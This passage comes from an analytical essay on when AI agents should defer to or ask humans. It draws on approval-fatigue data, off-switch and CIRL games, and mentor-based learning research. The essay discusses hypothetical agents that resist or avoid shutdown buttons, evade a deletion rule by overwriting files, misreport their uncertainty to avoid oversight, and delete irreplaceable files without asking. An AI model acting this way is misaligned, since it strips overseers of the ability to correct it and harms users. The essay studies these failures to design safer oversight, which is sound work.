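In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (Flowhat, 2026) gives an earlier figure of 93%, which it attributes to Anthropic.

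A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. In the folder example, a user who made no mistakes would approve 90% of deletions, because 90% are harmless. A 97% approval rate there would mean e was 0.7. But if 97% of requests were harmless, the same rate would be consistent with no mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Measuring e requires a test in which the researchers know which commands are dangerous. Hyrax relays the results of one such test, in which human testers caught a disguised dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier that screens the agent's commands blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' results correspond to an e of about 0.86, which would make asking in the folder example worth about −9.3, far worse than leaving the files alone.

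They also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from roughly 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. In the folder example, this drop would lower the value of asking from −8.6 to −11, the same as deleting the files without asking.

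These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary requests, because a disguised command is harder to catch than a plainly described deletion. Part of the decline could reflect differences between the people or tasks in short and long sessions, unless the test assigned session lengths at random. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, which it used to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

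Even so, the results differ sharply from the off-switch game's model of human error, in which people rarely allow a seriously harmful action. Someone who approves out of habit may approve a dangerous command as readily as a harmless one. The slope of her a(U) is then close to zero, so by the theorem a robot has little reason to wait for her.

Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they probably reject some because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. This suggests that they watch how the work is going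 overall instead of checking each step.

### Getting a more reliable answer

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask fewer questions. The companion report by Bengio and colleagues describes Microsoft's proposal to refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to human reviewers. Another way to ask fewer questions is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

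Asking fewer questions would not be enough, based on the figures Hyrax cites. Even early in a session, people failed to block about 83% of the dangerous commands, roughly twice the 40% failure rate at which asking stops being worthwhile in the folder example. Filtering the questions also adds a risk, because nobody reviews a harmful action that the filter treats as routine.

A more specific question may make wrong approvals less likely. *Designing for Doubt* recommends that an agent name exactly what is missing from an instruction. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. Before a high-impact change, it should state the consequences and ask for approval of that exact action. The paper also recommends defining "high-impact" in a policy tied to specific tools, so that the definition does not depend on how the agent interprets the user's wording.

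In the folder example, asking "May I clear out the old files?" makes it easy for the user to say yes quickly. She can see what to check if the agent instead asks, "May I permanently delete these 40 files? I found no other copy of three of them." This wording also gives her information that only the agent had, as reporting the type of code did in the operating-system example.

The agent still writes the question, so the question can pass on any mistake in the agent's causal model to the user. The coding agent that followed folder links to a developer's live files could have sincerely asked for permission to delete what it thought were copies. Bengio and colleagues also cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

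The agent could also ask someone else. Suppose the user wrongly approves 30% of harmful deletions and asking her reduces the payoff by 1, while a colleague who manages the backups wrongly approves 10% and asking him reduces it by 4. After these reductions, asking the user is worth 2 and asking the colleague is worth 3, so his greater reliability outweighs the larger reduction. If the agent needs approval from two people as reliable as the user, and their errors are independent, only 9% of harmful deletions will be wrongly approved by both, and asking both is worth 5.2. But if they rely on the same misleading summary and always make the same mistakes, asking both is worth only 1, less than the 2 from asking one of them.

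A classifier can also check commands and block those that look dangerous. In the test that Hyrax cites, its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. But only the user can say whether she has another copy of her photographs.

The agent should not choose whom to ask based on the answer they are likely to give. A company could require every request to delete financial records to go to the same records manager, so that the agent would gain nothing by knowing which of her colleagues always says yes.

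## When the agent is confident in the wrong goal

Having a reliable person to ask doesn't help if the agent sees no reason to ask. Suppose the agent in the folder example puts the chance that some files are the only copies at 0.1%, when it is really 10%. It values deleting the files at 9.79 (0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 200) and asking at 8.99 (0.999 × 10 − 1 for the query), so it deletes them. At the true probability, deleting is worth −11 and asking is worth 8, so deleting without asking leaves the user 19 worse off.

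The agent's arithmetic is correct. On its estimate, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.2 but causes a loss of 1. If it had put the chance at 1%, its estimate would still have been too low by a factor of ten, but it would have asked, because the expected loss would have been 2. Asking when uncertain therefore still works when the agent is moderately overconfident. It fails once the estimate drops below 0.5%, and the agent can't tell from its own calculation that the estimate is too low.

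The agent could also be mistaken about the user's goal rather than her disks. If it knew that there were no other copies of the files but was wrongly 99.9% sure that she didn't want them, the figures would be the same.

### Treating a refusal as a mistake

Confidence also affects how much error in a person's answers an agent will tolerate before it stops asking. In the hotel example, Rob thinks a booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and he gains only 0.5 by letting her decide. Neth then supposes that her reply is misleading with a small probability ε, because the line is noisy or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Letting her decide is now worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking at once is worth 40. If ε is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without consulting her.

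Suppose ε is 2%, and Rob hears Alice's reply but keeps control. If she says no, the probability that she would like the hotel falls from 90% to about 16%. By his figures, a hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes loses only 5, so booking it is still worth about 2.8 on average. He would therefore book the hotel whichever answer she gave.

Overruling an unreliable answer can be sensible, as in the example of the car with the toddler, and Neth accepts this when the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. If answers can mislead, designers must instead correctly specify the agent's prior over those preferences, which Neth expects to be equally hard.

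Some agents may prefer not to get an answer. Neth notes that agents can prefer to avoid information if they use a range of probabilities when the evidence does not support a single figure. This is awkward because designers might choose such an agent for its caution.

### An error in the reward formula

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the off-switch game as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In this framework, a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows it, and the robot learns about it from her behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers give the robot a faulty formula to learn with.

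In Carey's game, the human knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She recommends an action, and the robot chooses which one to take. A safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it gains 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot then scores the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since she can gain at most 2 in any other game, her average is negative whatever she does.

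The faulty robot is as unsure about θ as the working one. Its doubt has no effect because the risky action looks better under both possibilities it considers. A shutdown button that the robot may choose to ignore has no effect either, so Carey tries several other designs.

| How the robot handles a shutdown instruction | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to obey | Negative |
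| A hard-coded rule makes it obey | 0.9 |
| The same rule applies, but the robot can avoid the state where the button works | Negative |
| The rule applies, and the robot also earns a large reward for shutting down | 0, because it shuts down even when it is working properly |
| The rule applies, and shutting down pays whatever the robot expected to earn by continuing | Positive if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, negative if avoiding it pays a little |

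In the second row, the human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot ignores her. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0. The last row is a version of utility indifference, which aims to leave a robot with no preference about being shut down. Carey points out that a robot could easily gain a little by avoiding the button, for example by using its parts for something else.

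Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The rest of the system should have no reason to remove this module, even if the system's prior or reward formula is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not build one. The sign error is invented, so the game shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how common it is.

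*Human Control* (2023) uses the same framework and proves that such an agent will follow a shutdown instruction if certain conditions hold. Two of them are that the agent can work out the human's values from what it has observed, and that the human never orders a shutdown when continuing would be better. An agent that is confident in the wrong goal fails the first condition.

### A consideration the agent cannot represent

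Leaving a feature out of the agent's model can do as much harm as giving a feature's weight the wrong sign. Suppose an agent ranks three files only by size, and a user tells it to keep the middle one, which contains her thesis. Depending on the sign of the weight it gives size, the agent can rank the largest or the smallest file first, but never the middle one, so it treats her order as a mistake.

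*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates this problem with a robot that receives a series of orders from a fallible person. The robot infers her preferences from the orders and then does what it thinks she would want. With a correct model, it does better than a robot that always obeys, because it learns to disobey her mistaken orders. A robot that follows every order can do no better than the person giving them.

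Robots whose models left out some of the features a person cared about disobeyed her too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, but they still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

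They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether those preferences would lead it to take the ordered action. If the model is adequate, they almost always should. Frequent mismatches suggest that a feature is missing, and the robot then obeys all later orders. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and as well when none were.

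Carey describes an error that this test would miss. Suppose a robot cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one when it tries to do either. It watches the human order the good action repeatedly and predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test. From then on, it performs the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never obeys a shutdown order.

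### Learning everything and then acting alone

A robot whose model is missing a feature will keep learning within that faulty model. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that even an agent very unsure of its goal may resist shutdown, because it expects to become surer later. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and describes it as a response to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

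The 2022 essay gives the example of an AI system that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence that people don't want blue paperclips. If the system picks one of the other two theories, it has an even chance of being right, so it expects half of the achievable value. If people can achieve more than half by themselves, letting them switch it off is better. With a million theories, a guess would be almost worthless, and deferring would look better still.

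The system can also stay switched on, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then produce what they prefer. It expects this to achieve nearly all of the possible value, which is better than guessing or shutting down, so a system that foresees this option will resist shutdown from the start. People get what they want if one of the three theories is correct. But if they want something else entirely, the system will have sincerely asked them about the wrong options.

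The system has a reason to defer only because it thinks people's behaviour is connected to the right goal. Designers would remove that reason if they made the system believe that watching people would teach it nothing more. If it believes that no observation can reduce its uncertainty about the goal, it will maximise the average of its theories, as Ramachandran and Amir's proof implies.

In exchanges reported in the 2022 essay, Russell replies that a system could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior gave zero probability to every other goal. With a broad prior, it would keep asking permission and acting cautiously. He adds that staying on to observe is itself an action, which the system would submit for approval unless it was guaranteed to be harmless. If the prior omitted the true goal but included one that gave people 99.9% of the value, he says, they would still probably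 do far better than by their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answers that a system stops asking when it expects no further evidence to be worth the trouble of getting it, which can happen well before it is certain. The agent in the folder example gives some probability to the files being the only copies, but it deletes them anyway because it expects the answer to be worth less than the trouble of asking.

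Russell's distinction between a low probability and zero still matters. Suppose the agent notices a failed backup, which is ten times as likely if the files are sole copies than if they aren't. Its estimate that they are sole copies rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and it asks. An agent that started from zero would stay at zero after any amount of evidence. The central question in the 2022 essay is whether a system could end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that nothing can correct. Carey's sign error is one such model, since the robot can learn θ perfectly and still choose the harmful action.

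### A broad prior or a duty to ask

Russell favours giving the agent more possibilities to consider, as do Milli and colleagues. This is reasonable, but Carey objects that nobody can compute with every possible world and every possible set of values. Programmers will have to use approximations that may leave out what later turns out to matter. The agent also has to give the right possibility a high enough probability to affect what it does. In the folder example, 0.1% was not enough.

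The alternative is to require the agent to ask regardless of what it believes, for example before every permanent deletion. When its estimate of 0.1% is right, this rule loses 0.8 per folder (8.99 instead of 9.79). When the true figure is 10%, the rule saves 19. The rule is worthwhile if the agent is this badly wrong in more than about 4% of the cases where it is this confident. A developer could estimate that share by checking a sample of the agent's confident decisions.

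The calculation assumes that the user answers correctly. If she approved 86% of harmful deletions, as the testers did with disguised commands, the agent would have to be badly wrong in about 35% of such cases for the rule to be worthwhile. A duty to ask therefore requires clearer questions and better-informed reviewers, so that the answers are reliable.

A designer could get a similar effect by never letting the agent's estimate fall below 1%, but this would distort every other calculation that uses the estimate. A rule about deletion leaves the agent's beliefs accurate and affects only one kind of action.

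A confident agent has a small incentive to avoid the rule, because it estimates that each question loses 0.8. It might overwrite the files instead of deleting them, much as Carey's robot avoided the button. The rule therefore works best if a separate program enforces it on every command that destroys data.

An agent might also defer because it cares about complying. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between heeding a shutdown request and evading it, even if everything afterwards is identical. Evading the request is itself disrespectful, so the agent has a reason to comply even when it has no doubt about its task. The paper acknowledges that this motive would be weak in an agent that cares little about what people want, so that agent would still need the rule on deletion.

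### Asking for help in CoinRun

A rule that requires an agent to ask covers only the actions someone listed in advance. In other cases, the agent itself would have to notice that its training no longer applies. Researchers at Berkeley and McGill tested this in CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues found that agents ran past a coin that had been moved.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, it could choose its own action or take one from the mentor. They compared methods of deciding when to ask by how often the agent got the coin when the mentor chose the action in a given share of steps.

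Five methods used the probabilities that the agent assigned to its possible actions. One of these asked for help when the probability of the most likely action fell below a threshold, which the researchers set from the agent's behaviour on ordinary levels. Two other methods used a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which scores how unusual an input is compared with the training data. One applied it to the image on the screen, and the other applied it to the agent's internal representation of that image.

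All seven methods did better than no help. But the five based on action probabilities rarely asked for help when the agent came to the coin in its new position. They usually asked at the far wall, after the agent had run past the coin. Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, did clearly better than these five and about as well as the novelty detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking did well because it brought in the mentor earlier in the level.

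To find out why the detectors missed the coin, the researchers trained two more systems to choose when to ask. Both trained on the test levels, which would be unrealistic in practice, and did far better than the other methods. The first, which received the screen image, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received only the agent's internal representation, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

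Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin. In training, the agent could earn its reward by running to the end, so it never needed to track the coin. A detector that depends on this representation has the same weakness as Milli and colleagues' robots with missing features, because it cannot react to changes in anything the agent does not represent.

Plaut summarises a follow-up study, *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert* (Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), in which the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The two best methods were asking when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold, and asking at random at each step. The more elaborate detectors, including Deep SVDD, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to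 ask. Plaut suggests that these detectors suit larger changes than a small yellow object in a new place. He calls all the methods moderately successful at best.

The threshold did worse than random timing in 2024 but was among the best methods in 2026, possibly because the mentor had a larger role. One late request at the wall is enough if the mentor then finishes the level, but in the earlier study a request produced only one action.

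Random timing works because an agent that fails to get the coin keeps playing. If it has a 1% chance of asking at each step, the chance that it still hasn't asked is 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The agent therefore seldom asks in a level that ends quickly with the coin, but almost always asks in one where it is stuck at the wall.

The late request is still useful only because reaching the wall does no harm, so the mentor can go back for the coin. If touching the wall killed the agent, and it took 100 steps to get there, then 37% of the time the agent would die before it asked. Plaut suggests testing a version of CoinRun with this change. The situation of the agent with the folder is more dangerous because it achieves its wrong goal as soon as the deletion command runs. It never gets stuck, so a delay would never prompt it to ask.

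CoinRun is also only one game, and a detector that misses a change involving the coin might catch other changes. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for studying more generally when an agent should yield control to an expert.

### Confidence in an answer

Language models also assign probabilities to what they produce, which could signal when to ask. In *Probabilities of chat LLMs are miscalibrated but still predict correctness on multiple-choice Q&A* (2025), Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of questions. They took the answer letter to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%.

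Models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, and more capable ones were no better calibrated. Earlier work had found that base models, which lack this training, are well calibrated and that their calibration improves with capability. But in both kinds of model, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. Chat training seems to distort the information about uncertainty without removing it.

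Plaut illustrates the difference with a model that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Suppose this model follows Chow's rule and abstains only when its expected loss is at least 0.25. A confidence of 0.8 implies an expected loss of 0.2, so the model gives every wrong answer. A developer who checked its answers against an answer key could set a confidence threshold of 0.85, which would separate every correct answer from every wrong one. An agent can therefore use such scores to decide when to ask, provided someone has set the threshold by testing.

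These probabilities are different from the confidence a model expresses in words, which Lin and colleagues found unreliable in agents. They also found that averaging over whole runs can hide overconfidence that appears only in later steps. Even accurate confidence at each step doesn't determine the chance that a whole task will succeed. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each of 50 steps will complete about 61% of tasks without an error if its errors are independent, but 99% if they all fall in the same 1% of runs.

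Even a perfectly calibrated answer may concern the wrong question. An agent could be 99% sure that a command will delete every file more than three years old, and be right 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the user wants those files deleted. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's probabilities covered which button to press next, not whether it should be heading for the wall.

A developer could also ask the model for the probability that the user wants these files deleted. But Plaut and his colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because each had one objectively correct answer. To check a model's confidence about goals, a developer would need records of what users wanted, including in unusual cases. A model that did well on ordinary clean-ups could still estimate a 0.1% chance that a folder held sole copies when it held the only copies of a family's photographs.

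All of these methods also rely on honest signals from the agent. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He wants requests for help to be part of training so that the agent learns to treat its objective as uncertain, and does not propose using them to catch agents that already have the wrong goal.

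## When errors are permanent or nobody can answer

An overconfident agent could learn from its mistakes. After a few bad deletions, the agent with the folder would raise its estimate of how often old files are the only copies, but the first bad deletion might already have destroyed a family's only photographs. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which works only if the agent can always make up for an error later.

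### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0. It can never leave either place, and nothing it has seen indicates which action is which.

The agent can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it finds out at once, but none of its later choices matter. Over 1,000 steps, it ends up 999 behind an agent that guessed right. Careful exploration doesn't help, because the agent has to guess to take its first exploratory step.

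Some common definitions of regret don't capture this failure. They compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, and every action in Hell is equally good, so an agent that went there would have no regret from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what a mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

Some errors that an agent cannot reverse are less serious because a person can fix them. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and can't get it back, though a person can. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and it asks for help if the robot enters one. Plaut therefore calls the errors that concern him "irreparable" rather than "irreversible". A robot can learn by dropping things if someone is there to pick them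 up, but an agent shouldn't learn by deleting photographs that have no other copy, because nobody can restore them.

### Learning with a mentor

An agent can solve the "Heaven or Hell" problem with one question if it can ask someone who knows the way. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent can consult a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows it the action they would take. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and never observes its rewards. The mentor does not have to be perfect, because the agent's regret is how much worse it does than the mentor.

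An agent that rarely meets the same situation twice would have to consult the mentor constantly unless it could reuse earlier answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalisation", meaning that what the mentor did in one state is nearly as good in a similar state:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here π(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in that state. If L is 2 and two states are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action from one state in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

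At each step, the agent does the following:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent looks for the most similar stored case in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that case is too different, or there is none, the agent consults the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the case.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also consults the mentor at random from time to time, which improves later proposals.

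The second step depends on the action as well as the situation. For example, an agent might propose deleting a folder of old invoices when the user chose to keep every similar folder it asked about. The agent has no similar deletion to rely on, so it consults her. It always takes the action she chooses, so consulting her amounts to deferring for a single step.

Both the regret and the number of questions provably grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero as T grows. The agent eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

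How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, both limits grow as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Over a million steps, the limit on questions is about 32,000 (3% of steps) with one dimension, 10% of steps with two, and 53% with ten. Real situations usually have far more than ten relevant features, so the agent could ask on almost every step for a very long time and still meet the guarantee.

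A falling average risk per step is not enough to prevent a catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calculates the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying the chances at every step. Suppose one agent runs for 10,000 steps with a 1% risk at each, and another runs for a million steps with a 0.1% risk at each. The second agent has the lower average risk, but its expected number of catastrophes is 1,000 instead of 100, and both agents are almost certain to cause at least one. The agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor it can ask for help, therefore has to approach zero as runs get longer, and the paper gives an algorithm that achieves this.

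That paper also proves that the algorithm needs some restriction on what the mentor might do. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. Both papers therefore assume that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from.

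The least realistic assumption is that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two states are. The detectors that missed the moved coin in CoinRun fell far short of this. The description of a state must also capture what matters. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which should carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk instead jumped at 3 mm, recording size as a plain number would make two very different cases look alike.

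The agent also has to observe the full state, and one part of the algorithm takes a lot of computation. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, though starting from a set of past examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks. The guarantee also depends on the mentor, so an agent that learns from someone who approves dangerous commands out of habit will do about as well as that person.

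### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask. The agent has already learned a policy that works in familiar situations. For each new input, it either commits (follows that policy) or abstains, which always earns 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. If the agent abstains, it does not find out what committing would have earned.

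The agent knows how far each input is from the most familiar one, where committing is worth more than 0. Liaw and Plaut also assume that the value of committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. This limits how much the agent can lose by committing on a slightly unfamiliar input.

Suppose a delivery drone learned to fly in still air and now has 1,000 days of work ahead. On a day with wind x, flying is worth 1 − x, and staying on the ground is worth 0. The drone doesn't have this formula. Its only information is that flying in still air is worth more than 0 and that the value changes by at most 1 for each unit of wind. Flying in a wind of 3 must therefore be worth more than −3.

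Liaw and Plaut's algorithm first sets a trusted region whose radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, or about 6.9 for 1,000 days. The algorithm then divides the region into bands, each 0.1 wide in this example. The drone never flies in winds outside the region. Inside it, the drone flies in each band until the results show that flying there is harmful.

| Wind | True value of flying | Lower limit the drone can work out | At first | After enough flights |
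|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Fly | Fly |
| 3 | −2 | −3 | Fly | Stay down |
| 6 | −5 | −6 | Fly | Stay down |
| 10 | −9 | −10 | Stay down | Stay down |

A flight in a wind of 3 earns −2. Values within a band differ by at most 0.1, so if the drone measures its results exactly, it learns from one such flight that flying anywhere in that band is worth at most −1.9, and it never flies there again. If the results are noisy, it needs more flights to be sure.

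The drone is cautious only outside the trusted region, so it will fly in a wind of 6 and lose 5 to learn that it shouldn't. The region also stays the same size however well the flights go. Liaw and Plaut suggest that a later algorithm could widen the region around bands that have proved good, and use each result to learn about neighbouring bands. A drone that moved outwards one band at a time would lose about 0.1 just above a wind of 1 before it risked losing 5.

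If the drone ran for a million days, the radius would be about 13.8, because a longer working life gives it more time to make up for a large loss. Whether an error in this model is irreparable therefore depends on how long the agent will run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the model has no equivalent of Hell, such as a crash that destroys the only drone.

In one dimension, the regret from mistakes inside the region grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. The agent also misses some gains outside the region, and these can add up to a large regret if extreme inputs are common. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no algorithm can guarantee a good result both when the drone can handle extreme wind and when it can't. Suppose the drone faced a wind of 1,000 on each of its 1,000 days. One trial flight could lose 999, but never flying could forgo 1,000 if the drone would have coped.

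Liaw and Plaut also ran simple simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 steps. A standard algorithm that ignores distance when exploring did well if extreme inputs were rare or committing was always worthwhile. When extreme inputs were common and committing to them was harmful, the standard algorithm had very large losses, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit.

Their guarantee requires each input to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which isn't true of real weather. It also requires the agent to know L, and the assumption of gradual change can fail badly when the agent is deleting files. Two folders can look identical to the agent, yet deleting one is worth +10 and deleting the other −200. The values change gradually only if the agent's description of a folder includes whether another copy exists, so the agent has to look for backups before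 it can judge which folders are similar.

Plaut suggests that agents might also learn from close calls. If a car passes within inches of another, it suffers no damage, but its driver learns that something was dangerous. Plaut notes that gradual change is a poor model of this too, because a near miss and a crash are almost the same situation with very different results.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

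An agent can also be cautious by doubting its causal model. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many world models, each a complete account of how its environment responds to actions. The agent keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It then picks the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

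Suppose an agent has three world models and can follow either a new plan or a familiar one.

| World model | Probability | Value of the new plan | Value of the familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new plan works well | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The new plan has a costly side effect | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The new plan ruins everything | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |

The new plan has the higher average, about 0.83. With β at 0.85, the agent keeps only the first model and chooses the new plan. With β at 0.95, it also keeps the second model, which lowers the new plan's worst case to 0.3, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. This rule avoids the scale problem of the worst-case rule for uncertain objectives, because all the models predict rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1.

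A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate the value of letting the mentor take over. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero.

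Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. If nobody has ever wiped the company's backups, for example, the agent probably won't either, even if its designers never thought to forbid it. The designers only have to limit the complexity of the events the guarantee covers. But the guarantee covers welcome events as well as harmful ones, so the agent would probably also wait for the mentor to try a better backup system first.

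The guarantee requires the true environment to be among the agent's world models. A large enough set of models makes this a mild assumption, but it also makes the calculation intractable. Plaut and colleagues avoid that calculation by measuring similarity, which is why their agent needs such an accurate measure.

Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to let a mentor act instead of asking them to approve the agent's plans. A mentor may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry out such a sequence.

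### When stopping is dangerous

Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is safe in every situation. This is often true before an agent starts a task but false once it is halfway through.

Suppose an agent is upgrading an online shop's database, which involves taking the shop offline, converting the records and reopening the shop. Halfway through the conversion, it finds a set of records that its instructions don't mention. Finishing has a 0.9 probability of being right, which would be worth 10, and a 0.1 probability of destroying important records, which would be worth −150, so its expected value is −6. The agent could instead restore the backup and reopen the shop, which gives up the upgrade and is worth −2. If it stops where it is, the shop stays offline and loses 4 an hour, or 40 over a ten-hour night.

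Doing nothing is therefore the worst of these choices if nobody replies before morning. Restoring the backup is a better fallback, even though it is more work for the agent.

The best fallback also changes as the task goes on. Before the shop goes offline, the agent can safely do nothing. During the conversion, it should restore the backup. Once the shop has reopened and taken new orders, restoring the backup would erase those orders, so the agent should leave the new version running, make no further changes and alert an engineer.

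A fallback can fail in the circumstances that call for it. A car that pulls over when it can't interpret its surroundings is more likely to need to do so on an unusual road, which may have nowhere to pull over. A backup may also turn out to be incomplete. Designers should therefore test fallbacks in unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones.

### Choosing the order of steps and the waiting time

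The agent could have avoided the dilemma by listing all the records before it took the shop offline. It could then have asked about the unfamiliar ones while the shop stayed open. Ignoring the engineer's time, asking at that point is worth 9 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0). If the agent asks halfway through and the engineer replies after h hours, the value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) − 4h = 8.8 − 4h

With a half-hour wait, this is 6.8, so checking first would have been worth 2.2 more. Lin and colleagues observe that agents tend to make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly, which is another reason to check at the start.

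The agent should also leave permanent steps until last. It could convert a copy of the database while the shop stays open, test the copy and only then switch over. The test shows whether the conversion is likely to work, and the agent can abandon the task at little loss any time before the switch. Some steps may be reversible only for a limited time, though. With iCloud's 30-day limit, for example, the agent has to find out within 30 days whether a deletion was right.

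If the agent does have to ask halfway through, the formula also shows that waiting is better than restoring the backup as long as the reply comes within 2.7 hours. Suppose the engineer always replies within half an hour if she is on duty, and otherwise nobody replies until morning. After half an hour of silence, the agent knows that no reply will come until morning, so it should restore the backup then. Waiting that half hour is worthwhile if the chance that she is on duty is more than about 19%.

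People should choose the fallback and the waiting time before the task begins. An agent that chooses them partway through has to rely on the causal model and inferred objective it has just started to doubt. Planning in advance also lets the engineer correct the plan before a mistake in it can do harm.

### The harm done by caution

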